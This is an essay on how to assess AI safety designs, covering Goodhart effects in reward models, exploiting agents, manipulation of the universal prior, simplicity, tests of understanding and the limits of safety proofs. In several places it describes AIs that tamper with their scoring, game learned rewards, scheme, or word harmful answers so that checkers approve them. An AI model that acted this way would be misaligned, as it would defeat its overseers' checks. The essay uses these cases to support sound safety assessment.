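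This is disappointing, but a plan worth 2.3 is still far better than a random one, which is worth 0. More searching also helps, since the best of a million plans scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

The result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the errors have heavy tails, so that the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$ (for any $x$ above 1). Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is then typically around 40, while the largest true value is about 3. The winner is almost always the plan with the largest error, and its true value averages about 0.08. With a million plans, that average falls to about 0.003, so searching more plans raises the winning score but tends to select a worse plan.

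Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They proved that if errors are independent of value and have heavy enough tails, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected value back down to that of a random choice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), written with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, they extended the result to language models. Developers often train these on a learned reward while penalising them for moving far from their original behaviour. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty without becoming any more useful. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result describes a possible failure and isn't evidence that existing systems have it.

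An assessor should therefore ask how large the worst errors could be. Tampering is a natural source of heavy-tailed errors, since a plan that takes over the scoring, as AIXI's would, can get the highest possible score regardless of its actual value. The proof also assumes that errors are unrelated to value. If the plans with the largest errors tend to be harmful, the outcome can be worse than a random choice.

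### Exploitation from outside

A system with inconsistent preferences can lose everything to someone who offers it trades. Economists call this a money pump. MIRI's talk gives the example of a person who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If she will pay one unit for each move to a city she prefers, she will pay one to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, another to go to San Jose, and a third to return to Berkeley. She is then back where she started with three fewer units, and she will keep making the same trades until she runs out.

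Less obvious inconsistencies can also be exploited. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but would take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one, offered only if a coin lands heads. Someone with both preferences who holds the $1 million gamble will pay a cent before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands heads, they will pay another cent to switch back. No utility function $u$ (a numerical score for each outcome) fits both preferences. If we set $u(0) = 0$, the first preference requires $u(1) > 0.9\,u(5)$ and the second requires $0.45\,u(5) > 0.5\,u(1)$, which is the same as $0.9\,u(5) > u(1)$.

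A money pump only works on an AI that acts on each preference as it comes up. An AI that remembers its trades could refuse the one that would complete a cycle, so inconsistent preferences alone don't prove that outsiders can exploit it. (Logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, has a comparable safeguard against traders.) Consistent preferences don't make an AI safe either. Schmidhuber's compressor ranks every outcome by a single number, so nobody could money-pump it, but it would still build the encryption device.

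Threats can exploit a perfectly consistent agent. Suppose an AI would lose 10 units of utility by giving in to a criminal's demand, and the criminal threatens to make it lose 1,000 if it refuses. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the criminal will carry out the threat, refusing has an expected loss of 50, so an AI that only compares the two losses gives in. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for the AI, the criminal can make up for a less believable threat by threatening something worse.

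A crude remedy is to put a floor under the utility function, a little below anything likely to happen unless somebody deliberately caused harm. If the floor is a loss of 100, the same threat has an expected loss of only 5, and the AI refuses. But the AI would then treat a loss of a million as no worse than a loss of 100, and would do nothing to prevent the larger one. Another remedy is a firm policy of never giving in, which removes the reason to threaten the AI as long as criminals know about the policy and believe it. A proposal that relies on such a policy has to explain how the AI would tell a threat from a warning, and what happens if someone carries out a threat anyway.

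In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), Christiano argued that outside agents could be manipulating AIXI's predictions through some of the programs it uses to make them. AIXI weights these programs by the universal prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

If a universe has simple laws, a short program can simulate it for long enough that intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that people in other universes use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could influence those decisions by controlling the part of their universe that the program outputs as its prediction. They would predict accurately until the program had gained enough weight in the overall prediction, and then make one false prediction at a moment that mattered.

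The manipulation works only if the beings' program outweighs the honest ones. An honest program must specify the laws of our universe and also locate the camera whose images it has to predict, which may take many bits. The beings can work out which cameras are worth predicting, so their program may not need to include that information. If it were ten bits shorter than an honest program, it would have about a thousand times the weight.

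One reply is that no real machine could run these programs, since simulating the history of a universe takes an enormous amount of computing. A prior could also penalise slow programs, as one that Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 does, but this would also penalise detailed honest models of our own universe. Another reply is that the manipulators can't keep deceiving the predictor, because a program that confidently makes a false prediction loses its weight. If all the manipulative programs together start with a thousand times the weight of the honest one, the honest one needs to gain only about ten bits on them to catch up. This limits how often they can deceive the predictor, but it doesn't help if a single false prediction is enough to cause a disaster. Sceptics also doubt that the manipulators would try, given how little they could know about the people they wanted to influence.

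The argument is speculative, and it applies directly only to designs that predict by weighing all possible programs. But an author who claims such a design is safe needs to answer it, because AIXI's formula has no step that would exclude the manipulators.

### The Omni Test

Many safety arguments rest on the assumption that the system won't know some fact or won't be able to do something. A reviewer can find these assumptions with the *Omni Test*, by asking what would happen if the AI suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the AI would then hurt us, the design has a bug, even if nobody expects the AI to become nearly that powerful.

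The article compares this to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if the next alignment were a century away, NASA would conclude that the program was mishandling some general case, which might come up in other ways.

Schmidhuber's compressor fails the test, since it would fill the world with encryption devices. The research adviser from the previous section fails too if it has aims of its own, because an omniscient adviser would know how to word a harmful answer so that every checker approved it. Dorikka's AI is a less obvious case. An omnipotent AI could make the deposit with certainty without a war, but a deposit that came with a war would get the same score as a harmless one, so nothing in the goal would make the AI choose the harmless one.

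A design can pass this check if the AI would pause on gaining unlimited power, even if it couldn't use that power well. Suppose operators plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press a stop button if they see one. This works only if they react in time. A design in which the AI detects the gain itself and stops until the operators have examined it doesn't depend on how fast they react.

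The same reasoning favours permitting approved actions over forbidding known bad ones. Suppose an AI discovers a million new options. If it is allowed to do anything except 1,000 forbidden things, it can immediately use almost all of them, but if it is restricted to 1,000 approved actions, it can't use any of the new ones until somebody approves them. MIRI's dialogue points out that operators then no longer need to forbid bad options before the AI uses them.

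Requiring approval delays useful new actions as well as harmful ones, and it protects people only if each approved category is narrow. "Send an email" covers every email anybody could write, including fraudulent ones. The ten thousand innocuous changes in the Friendly AI Game would also get past an operator who approved them one at a time.

Almost every AI in use now would probably fail the Omni Test, and so would any safety case that relies on the system being unable to cause a catastrophe, even if that case is sound for the present model. The test is therefore more useful for identifying a safety argument's assumptions than for deciding whether to release a system this year. The article allows guesses about an AI's limits as a second line of defence. For example, engineers might put the computer inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case an AI they designed not to seek outside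 contact does so anyway.

### Is security the right standard?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks this approach borrows too much from computer security. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he put the chance of doom at around 5%, so he doesn't dismiss the danger. But he argues that security engineers face an opponent who looks for flaws, while developers training an AI do not. He agrees that security thinking would be appropriate if a badly trained AI became an adversary, but he thinks research should focus on not producing one.

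He also thinks that training has become much better at conveying what developers mean. One of his examples is a study of the language model RoBERTa, in which researchers gave it a task whose examples fitted both a superficial pattern and a grammatical one. Versions trained on little text tended to rely on the superficial pattern, while the version trained on the most, about 30 billion words, often relied on the grammatical one. If this continues, a broadly trained system may generalise from a few patches roughly as its developers hoped, and the heroin story would end after those few patches.

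Others have added that neural networks tolerate changes that would break secure software, such as removing random parts. They also object that security researchers usually expect a critic to demonstrate an attack, while critics of AI designs often only describe one. People remember the predicted failures that came true and forget the rest, which rewards critics for predicting too many.

Yudkowsky's side replies that a search can find flaws without any intent to exploit them. Training searches a vast number of possible networks for one that scores well. If gaming the score works better than doing the task as intended, the search will tend to find a network that games it. A finished system can also exploit a flaw without anyone being hostile, as Schmidhuber's compressor would by building its encryption device. Hostile outsiders can exploit flaws too. Players have beaten superhuman Go programs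 with simple strategies that target gaps in their play, and users often get chatbots to answer questions they should refuse.

The reply is right about strong search, but not every AI searches strongly. A network that imitates what a careful person would write doesn't search all possible texts for the highest-scoring one. Even a system that does choose by score can do well if its errors have light tails, as the best-of-1,000 calculation shows. An assessor can often decide how much of the security standard to apply by finding the places where the design selects something. At each one, the assessor should ask how many options the system compares, how wrong the score could be for the worst of them, and whether an outsider can add options. A chatbot that picks the better of two drafts hardly needs the full standard, but a planner that compares a billion actions using a score it could tamper with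 does, even if its makers trained it well and it isn't hostile to them.

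## Check that the design is simple and can be understood

When an assessor finds no way to exploit a design, there may be none, or the design may be too complicated for anyone to spot one. The computer scientist Tony Hoare described both cases in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (1980). He said there are two ways to design software, which are to make it "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies".

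Hoare had learned this from failure. In the 1960s he was responsible for a large set of programs at the British computer maker Elliott Brothers, which abandoned them after more than thirty man-years of work. Nobody had planned how the programs would share the computer's memory, because each programmer expected some other part of the system to handle it. The company's own software then filled the memory and left customers no room for theirs. A senior manager told Hoare that he had let his programmers do things he didn't understand. Hoare thought the manager was out of touch, because he believed no one person could understand a whole modern software product, but he later decided the manager was right. From then on he let his programmers do only what he understood, and his teams began to deliver on time.

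Hoare considered the simple way far more difficult, partly because it means accepting limited aims. Complication can also come from lacking the right concept. As a young programmer, Hoare invented Quicksort, a fast sorting method, but found it very hard to explain. After he learned about recursion, which lets a procedure call itself, he could write it out clearly. So before rejecting a proposal as too complicated, an assessor can ask whether the author could restate it more simply.

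### Count the assumptions

To judge how simple a design is for safety purposes, an assessor should count the assumptions on which the safety argument rests. The length of the specification or program is a poor guide. For example, a list of a thousand approved actions is much longer than the rule "do nothing harmful", but the list mainly needs somebody to have checked its entries properly, while the rule is safe only if the AI can recognise harm in every situation it meets.

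Suppose an argument needs twenty assumptions, each 95% likely to be true and independent of the others, and a rival argument needs only five. The chances that all of them hold are

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{5} \approx 0.77.$$

Each assumption looks safe on its own, but the longer argument has twenty of them and is more likely to fail than to hold. Each would have to be about 98.7% likely for the longer argument to be as likely to hold as the shorter one.

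The 36% is the chance that the argument works, but the design might still be safe for reasons its author never gave. The figure also depends on the assumptions being independent. If they tend to hold or fail together, the chance is higher, up to 95%. If no two fail in the same circumstances, it can be as low as zero, because twenty 5% chances of failure then add up to 100%.

Merging assumptions shortens the list without changing the product of their probabilities, but it makes a weak assumption easier to overlook. For example, "The checkers catch every harmful answer" requires that the checkers have enough time, that they know enough chemistry, and that no answer is worded well enough to mislead them. If each of these is 95% likely and they are independent, the merged assumption is only about 86% likely. An assessor should therefore split assumptions until each is easy to judge. The calculation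 still leaves out any assumption that nobody wrote down, such as the Elliott programmers' belief that something else was managing the memory.

### Seven keys and one hash

In MIRI's dialogue, a security expert named Coral explains the difference between adding safeguards and removing assumptions. Her example is a computer that has to check users' passwords. A worried programmer hides the password file in a special part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could encrypt that key as well, and end up with seven keys in seven hiding places.

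If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But an attacker who can read two of the hiding places has probably found a way to read the whole disk, perhaps through a flaw in the extra code, and so can read the other five.

To put made-up numbers on this, say that the code for hiding each key has a 0.5% chance of containing a bug that exposes the entire disk. With $n$ keys, the attacker's chance of success is

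$$1 - 0.995^n\,(1 - 0.1^n).$$

The risk is about 10% with one key, 2.0% with two and 1.6% with three, then rises to 3.4% with seven. With three keys, almost all the remaining risk comes from bugs, and each new key adds another place for one.

Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is the result of a calculation that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer performs the same calculation on whatever she types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file gets only the hashes, and can't log in by typing one.

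Unlike the argument for the first design, the argument for the hash doesn't have to assume that nobody can read the disk. When another character concludes that the expert has made the system simpler, Coral corrects her, saying that the expert has made the reasoning about the system simpler. Coral would still stop people from reading the file, as a fallback in case someone finds a way to reverse the hash. Fallbacks are worth having if they don't make the system harder to understand or create new ways to attack it. But she wants one main defence that should work by itself. In her example, an amateur encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes in a row, confident that nobody could break all of them, and an intern at the US National Security Agency breaks them all in an afternoon.

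The German Enigma cipher machine shows how an addition can weaken a design. Enigma passed each letter through three rotating wheels, whose wiring replaced it with another. According to Yudkowsky, its makers added a reflector in 1926 that sent the letter back through all three wheels. This roughly doubled the number of substitutions and let operators decrypt a message with the same settings they used to encrypt it. But the reflector also prevented the machine from ever encrypting a letter as itself.

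Codebreakers could therefore guess a phrase that a message probably contained and slide it along the encrypted text. If any letter of the guess lined up with the same letter in the encrypted text, that position was wrong. If the encrypted text otherwise looks random, this check rules out $1 - (25/26)^{20}$, or about 54%, of the wrong positions for a 20-letter guess, without knowing any wheel settings. Someone who judged Enigma by its number of substitutions would have counted the reflector as an improvement.

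### Simple designs can still surprise

Fewer assumptions are not always better, and Coral acknowledges that two true assumptions are better than one false one. An argument that rests on a single assumption that is 60% likely to be true is weaker than the argument above, which rests on five assumptions at 95% each. An author who removes an assumption should therefore show that the argument no longer needs it. Leaving a needed assumption unstated makes the argument look simpler but does not reduce the risk.

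A short specification can also have consequences that its author missed, as AIXI's did. Yudkowsky describes an exercise that MIRI used to teach new researchers this. The newcomer writes a simple program that would do something useful and difficult if it ran on a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine with unlimited speed and memory. A newcomer who can't think of one writes a simple program that would destroy the world instead. The senior researchers then argue about what the program would really do.

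Suppose a proposed program searches all possible programs for the shortest one that reproduces a century of weather records, then prints that program's forecast for tomorrow. Its author expects it to find a compact theory of the atmosphere. But the records also contain copying errors, wartime gaps and bad readings from broken thermometers, and the chosen program has to reproduce those too. The shortest way to do that might be to simulate the history of the planet, including the people who kept the records. If Christiano is right about the universal prior, someone inside such a simulation might tamper with the forecast. The proposal's few lines of code don't mention people, so a reader could check every line without thinking of them.

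A rule from arithmetic has the same property without a hypercomputer. It is easy to follow, but few people could guess what it will do with a given number. The rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes ten steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232.

### Test whether a reader understands it

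A person can follow the description of a design without being able to predict what the design leads to, so an assessor shouldn't rely on readers who say they understand it. It is better to test a reader who didn't write the design by asking questions about it.

A reader who understands the design should be able to predict what it will do in a new case. For example, someone who understands hashed passwords can work out that a website can't remind users of a forgotten password, only let them choose a new one, because it doesn't have the old one. Someone who has only learned that hashing is secure may not realise this.

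Can the reader name the assumption behind each safeguard? For hashed passwords, a good answer would look something like this:

| Safeguard | What it assumes | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| One-way hash | Nobody can reverse the calculation | Anyone who reads the file can recover the passwords |
| Restricted access to the file | No bug lets an attacker get round the restriction | The attacker gets the hashes and can start guessing weak passwords |
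| Salt (random characters added to each password before hashing) | Every user has a different salt | The attacker can test each guess against all users at once |

Writing the table also helps to find what is missing. None of these safeguards protects a password while it is still in the computer's memory after the user types it, and an attacker might learn something from how long the computer takes to answer.

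Finally, can the reader explain each step without help from the author? This is much easier if the author has divided the argument into steps that people can check one at a time. Hoare quotes a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing recommended this for programs and compared it to checking an addition. Someone who has only the final total must redo the whole sum. If the column totals and carries are also written down, the checker can check each column separately and then do one small addition. Several people could share that work, and they would know which column contained any error they found.

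Psychologists have evidence that asking people to explain something reveals more than asking whether they understand it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

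People rated their understanding of a mechanism higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). This matters for AI designs because a safety argument mostly describes a mechanism.

Some of the drop may have other causes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. For example, somebody who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. The training on the scale should have reduced this confusion, but may not have removed it. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their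 understanding of unrelated things. Part of the drop therefore seems to be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. The written explanation is more useful to an assessor than the new rating, because the assessor can see where the explanation breaks off.

Experts can also overestimate how well they understand something. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people with more education judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately, but overestimated it for topics from their own college major. They seem not to have noticed how much detail they had forgotten. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Nobody in these experiments was assessing an AI design, so we can't tell from them how much people would overestimate their understanding of one.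 But the results are a reason to test experts too, without the design's author or an AI at hand.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose making such tests part of the approval of advanced AI systems. They worry that time pressure and AI-written documents will lead to safety cases that are coherent but that nobody understands. The decision-maker would have to show that they understand four things: the safety justification, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, they would have to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change in other circumstances, challenge it, and say how to revise it. The tests include defending the safety case without AI assistance and responding to plausible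 AI output that contains a logical flaw.

No one could do all this for every part of a large system, so the method is more permissive than Hoare's rule. The decision-maker may rely on other people's understanding, but has to give grounds for trusting it. She also keeps a register of what she doesn't grasp and whether her decision depends on it. If she doesn't know how a particular evaluation works internally and only its result matters, she can record the gap and go on. If the decision turns on an assumption she only half understands, she has to resolve the gap, find someone she has good reason to rely on, or decline to decide. The method also requires a search for simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. (The 36% calculation contains one, since real assumptions are hardly ever exactly independent.)

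A team of four tried the method for twelve weeks on a fictional robot company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims of its own. But the safety case covered only use inside Google. It also ruled out only "severe harm", which Barrett and colleagues took to mean losses of more than $1 billion, while the robot company's limit was $10 million. A reader who remembered only the conclusion that scheming could not cause severe harm would have missed both differences. Instead of deciding whether to deploy the agent, the team ended up making a smaller decision about whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

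Writing the statements of understanding forced team members to admit gaps in their grasp of a case they had helped build, which fits Rozenblit and Keil's findings. But nobody has taken the team's tests yet, so it isn't known whether people who pass make better decisions.

### When the system cannot be simple

Advocates of simple designs usually say that requiring simplicity needn't rule out useful AI, even though human values and trained neural networks are complicated, because the safety argument can be much simpler than the system. The argument for hashing, for example, doesn't depend on how the rest of the computer works.

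Suppose a network with a billion adjustable numbers chooses the doses for an insulin pump, and a small separate device blocks any dose above a daily maximum set by the patient's doctor. Nobody can follow the network's calculation, but no patient will get more than the maximum as long as the device works and there is no other route to the pump. An engineer can check both conditions without knowing anything about the network.

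The reply works because the claim is only that patients won't get too much insulin. Too little is also dangerous, and the device would not prevent that. Anyone who claims that patients get the *right* dose still has to make an argument about the network.

A design that is supposed to make a powerful AI pursue what people value in everything it might do has the same problem as the claim about the right dose. The author may write "the network has learned what people value" as a single assumption, but it has as many parts as human values do, and the network could be wrong about any of them. The author could claim less, as Hoare advised, and accept a less useful system. Someone who shares Pope's view of training could answer that a network can learn all of these values from enough data without anyone listing them, much as children do. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from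 how the network behaves, and a very capable system will act in situations where nobody has been able to observe it.

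## Check what the proofs cover

A mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody has observed. If an engineer proves that a pump never exceeds a maximum dose, this holds for every patient, including those who were never part of a test. But a proof only shows that a formal statement is true of a mathematical model. An assessor should therefore ask three questions about any proof of safety:

1. Is the proof correct?
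2. Does the formal statement say what its author meant?
3. Does the mathematical model match the real system?

### A proven password checker that leaks

Yudkowsky gives an example of a system that fails even though the proofs about it are correct. A program guards a dangerous action. It compares whatever someone types with a stored 20-character password and replies "Yep" or "Nope". The builder proves that the program can't perform the action without receiving the password and can't send any reply except those two words. He inspects the chip under a microscope for extra transistors that might invalidate the proofs. Then he locks the machine in a fortress, with a network cable as its only connection to the outside.

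An attacker can get the password through the cable by timing the replies. The program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts with the right character. Once the attacker has found the first character, he can find the rest the same way.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each comparison takes 10 nanoseconds and that network delays make the reply times vary by about 1,000 nanoseconds. A single reply is useless to the attacker, but the average of a million replies varies by only

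$$\frac{1{,}000}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} = 1 \text{ nanosecond},$$

so a difference of 10 is easy to see. With 95 possible characters in each of 20 positions, he needs at most 95 × 20 × 1,000,000 = 1.9 billion tries. Guessing whole passwords at random would take more than $10^{39}$.

Both of the builder's proofs are correct. But he meant to prove that nobody could learn the password from the machine, and he proved only that it would never send any other words. His model also described what the program replies but not when, so he couldn't have written down the statement he needed, that the timing of a reply doesn't depend on the password. The microscope didn't help either, because the leak came from transistors that were supposed to be there.

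The fix is to make every reply take the same time. Yudkowsky notes that real systems have had this flaw, and that researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on web servers in 2003.

### What a formal statement is good for

A formal statement of a design is useful even if nobody has proved the design safe, because a critic can use it to show a flaw decisively, as Hay did with AIXI. When a proposal is written in ordinary language, its author can always reply that he meant something else.

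IronFleet is a program that keeps copies of data on several servers in agreement. Its developers wrote proofs for it and had a computer check every step. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the specification didn't stop a server from carrying out the same request twice. They changed seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against duplicates, and it still passed the checker.

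The developers replied that they already knew this. They had claimed that IronFleet was linearizable (roughly, that the servers behave like one machine handling one request at a time), and they didn't take that term to rule out duplicates. The two sides still disagreed about what "linearizable" meant, but they agreed about what the specification allowed, and the developers added a comment to the code to make that clear.

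Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that disables random parts of a program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification doesn't require the disabled part. An assessor can do something similar with an AI design by looking for the worst system that would still satisfy the formal statement.

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have spent years criticising security proofs, but *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) also describes their benefits. Proofs make authors more precise, and they rule out some kinds of attack so that testers can concentrate on the others. An obstacle in a proof sometimes points to a real attack. The paper also warns that authors who change a protocol just to make the proof work can make it more complicated and open it to attacks outside the model. Koblitz and Menezes would rather call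 these proofs "arguments", because readers feel free to question an argument, while a proof intimidates non-specialists.

Failing to find a proof doesn't show that a design is flawed. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any verifier that never certifies anything false must fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases that are safe, however much computing power it has.

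### How often proven things fail

Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, wrote that he feared someone would prove an AI design safe, and that the proof or its formal definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. He said that this "happens a lot in cryptography", even after decades of research into such proofs. He expected proving an AI safe to be even harder, and AI researchers would not have decades to improve their methods.

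*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces this warning in a critique of MIRI by Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thought Dai had understated the danger, because the AI's own model of the world might also be wrong in a way that didn't show until the AI had changed its surroundings. Karnofsky put the chance of a very bad outcome above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety argument. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure, so it is better to treat it as a guess.

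Other evidence supports what Dai said about cryptography. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs that turned out to have errors, most of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. Judging by the publication dates in their list, researchers took between two and eleven years to find the errors, with a median of about seven. The list doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out proofs without known errors. An error in a proof doesn't always make the scheme insecure, and authors have repaired some of the proofs. But some errors are serious. The encryption method OCB2 came with a security proof in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, and researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018.

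Koblitz and Menezes partly blame conference deadlines and the custom of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. More careful reviewers might catch mistakes in a proof, but they could still miss a model that doesn't match the real system.

In 2009, the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published a proof that Bluetooth pairing was secure, but his model didn't match how real devices worked. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and both calculate a shared secret key from the points. Someone between the devices could swap the points, so each device also displays a six-digit number calculated from them, and the owner checks that the numbers match. Lindell's model treated each point as a single object, so the six-digit number depended on both coordinates. Real devices calculated it from the $x$-coordinates alone.

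Nine years later, Biham and Neumann published an attack that replaces each $y$ with zero and leaves $x$ unchanged, so the displayed numbers still match. Each device multiplies the point it receives by a secret random number. If both numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices end up with a key of zero, which the attacker knows.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, failed in a similar way twice. A 2001 proof covered its encryption but left out the padding that fills up each message. Two years later, researchers recovered parts of the encrypted text by observing how servers rejected badly padded messages. The designers revised the protocol, and in 2011 other researchers published a new proof, which assumed that a server doesn't reveal why it rejects a message. In 2013, researchers worked out the reason from the server's response times, much as Yudkowsky's attacker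 does.

Most of these were proofs that people wrote and checked by hand. Machine-checked software has done better, and two studies looked for the bugs that remain.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a chip. They built a tool, Csmith, that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the majority was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

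One of the 11 was CompCert, which has machine-checked proofs that its middle stages preserve a program's meaning. Besides a few crashes, Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proofs didn't cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC chip. The chip stores a certain number in 16 bits, so the number can't go below −32,768. The model had no such limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, though another program caught the error before it did any harm.

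The team found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proven middle stages after about six years of processor time, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs there. In GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 of the 79 bugs they reported were in the middle stages. CompCert's main developer responded to the study by extending the proofs to more of the front end.

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet and two similar systems, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, checked whether bugs in one system also existed in the others, and ran the programs while a tool duplicated and reordered messages and interrupted writes to disk. They found 16 bugs:

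| Where the bugs lay | Number | What failed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proven part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | The model didn't match the system | Verdi assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Specification | 2 | The statement didn't say what was meant | A check in a Chapar program tested a condition that was already known to be true, so it could never fail |
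| Tools around the proof checker | 3 | The proof check itself | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's tools reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the team spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. In four widely used systems without such proofs, a sample of 555 bug reports from one year included 12 protocol bugs. The team warns against comparing the totals, because the proven systems were small research prototypes, and three systems are too few for a reliable failure rate. But both studies found that proofs worked well where they applied. A proven part can go wrong only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools happen to miss it.

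A working proof checker therefore establishes whether the proof is correct, but not whether the proved statement matches what its author meant or whether the model matches the real system. The statement and the model are likely to be harder to get right for an AI than for a compiler, because engineers can say fairly exactly what a C program should do. Errors in them may also matter more, because an AI that searches for high scores may find whatever the model left out.

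### Is the list of requirements complete?

A proof that a design meets every requirement on a list doesn't show that the list is complete. The password checker met all its builder's requirements. He could add a requirement that every reply take the same time, but the chip's power consumption or radio emissions might still reveal the password. He can't tell from the list itself whether anything is missing. Two teams with very different AI designs might not even agree on what the list should include.

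One solution is to find a single criterion that implies the separate requirements. Researchers at MIRI did this for a problem about probability. Suppose someone asks a computer whether a far-off digit of π is a 7, and it hasn't had time to calculate the digit. It should still give a sensible probability, and researchers had many separate ideas about what "sensible" required. For example, the probabilities should be consistent with each other, and the computer should learn from patterns.

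Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain their criterion as a stock market. A share in a statement $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The computer's probability for $\phi$ on day $n$ is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Let $W_n$ be what a trader's holdings are worth on day $n$. The computer is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy can achieve both

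$$\inf_n W_n > -\infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_n W_n = \infty.$$

In other words, nobody can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the computer always charges 50 cents for a share in "the $n$th digit of π is 7". As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of these statements are true. A trader who sells one share a day receives 50 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, so he makes about 40 cents a day forever. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so its price has to approach 10 cents for digits it has no quicker way of predicting. Or suppose the computer keeps charging 45 cents each for a statement and its opposite. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting \$1 back, so a logical inductor's two prices have to approach a total of \$1.

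*Logical Induction* (2016) proves formal versions of ten requirements from this one criterion and describes an algorithm that meets it. The criterion also covers any requirement that nobody thought to list, if violating it would give some efficient trader unlimited profit.

Nobody knows a similar criterion for a safe AI. The market works because a proof can eventually settle whether a statement is true, and because profit measures very different mistakes on the same scale. For safety, we would need a way to settle whether an outcome was good, and nobody has formally defined what a good outcome is. A logical inductor may also make many mistakes before its prices become accurate, since its criterion only forbids traders from making unlimited profits. That is acceptable when it is predicting digits of π, but people might not survive a powerful AI's early mistakes.

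### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability that the AI will violate the specification.

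These parts match the three questions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the verifier's limit on the probability of a violation, and let the three $q$'s be the probabilities that the proof is wrong, that the specification permits something harmful, and that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + q_{\text{proof}} + q_{\text{specification}} + q_{\text{model}}.$$

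Suppose $\varepsilon$ and $q_{\text{proof}}$ are each one in a million, and the other two are 2% each. The total risk is then at most about 4%, and an even better proof would hardly lower that limit.

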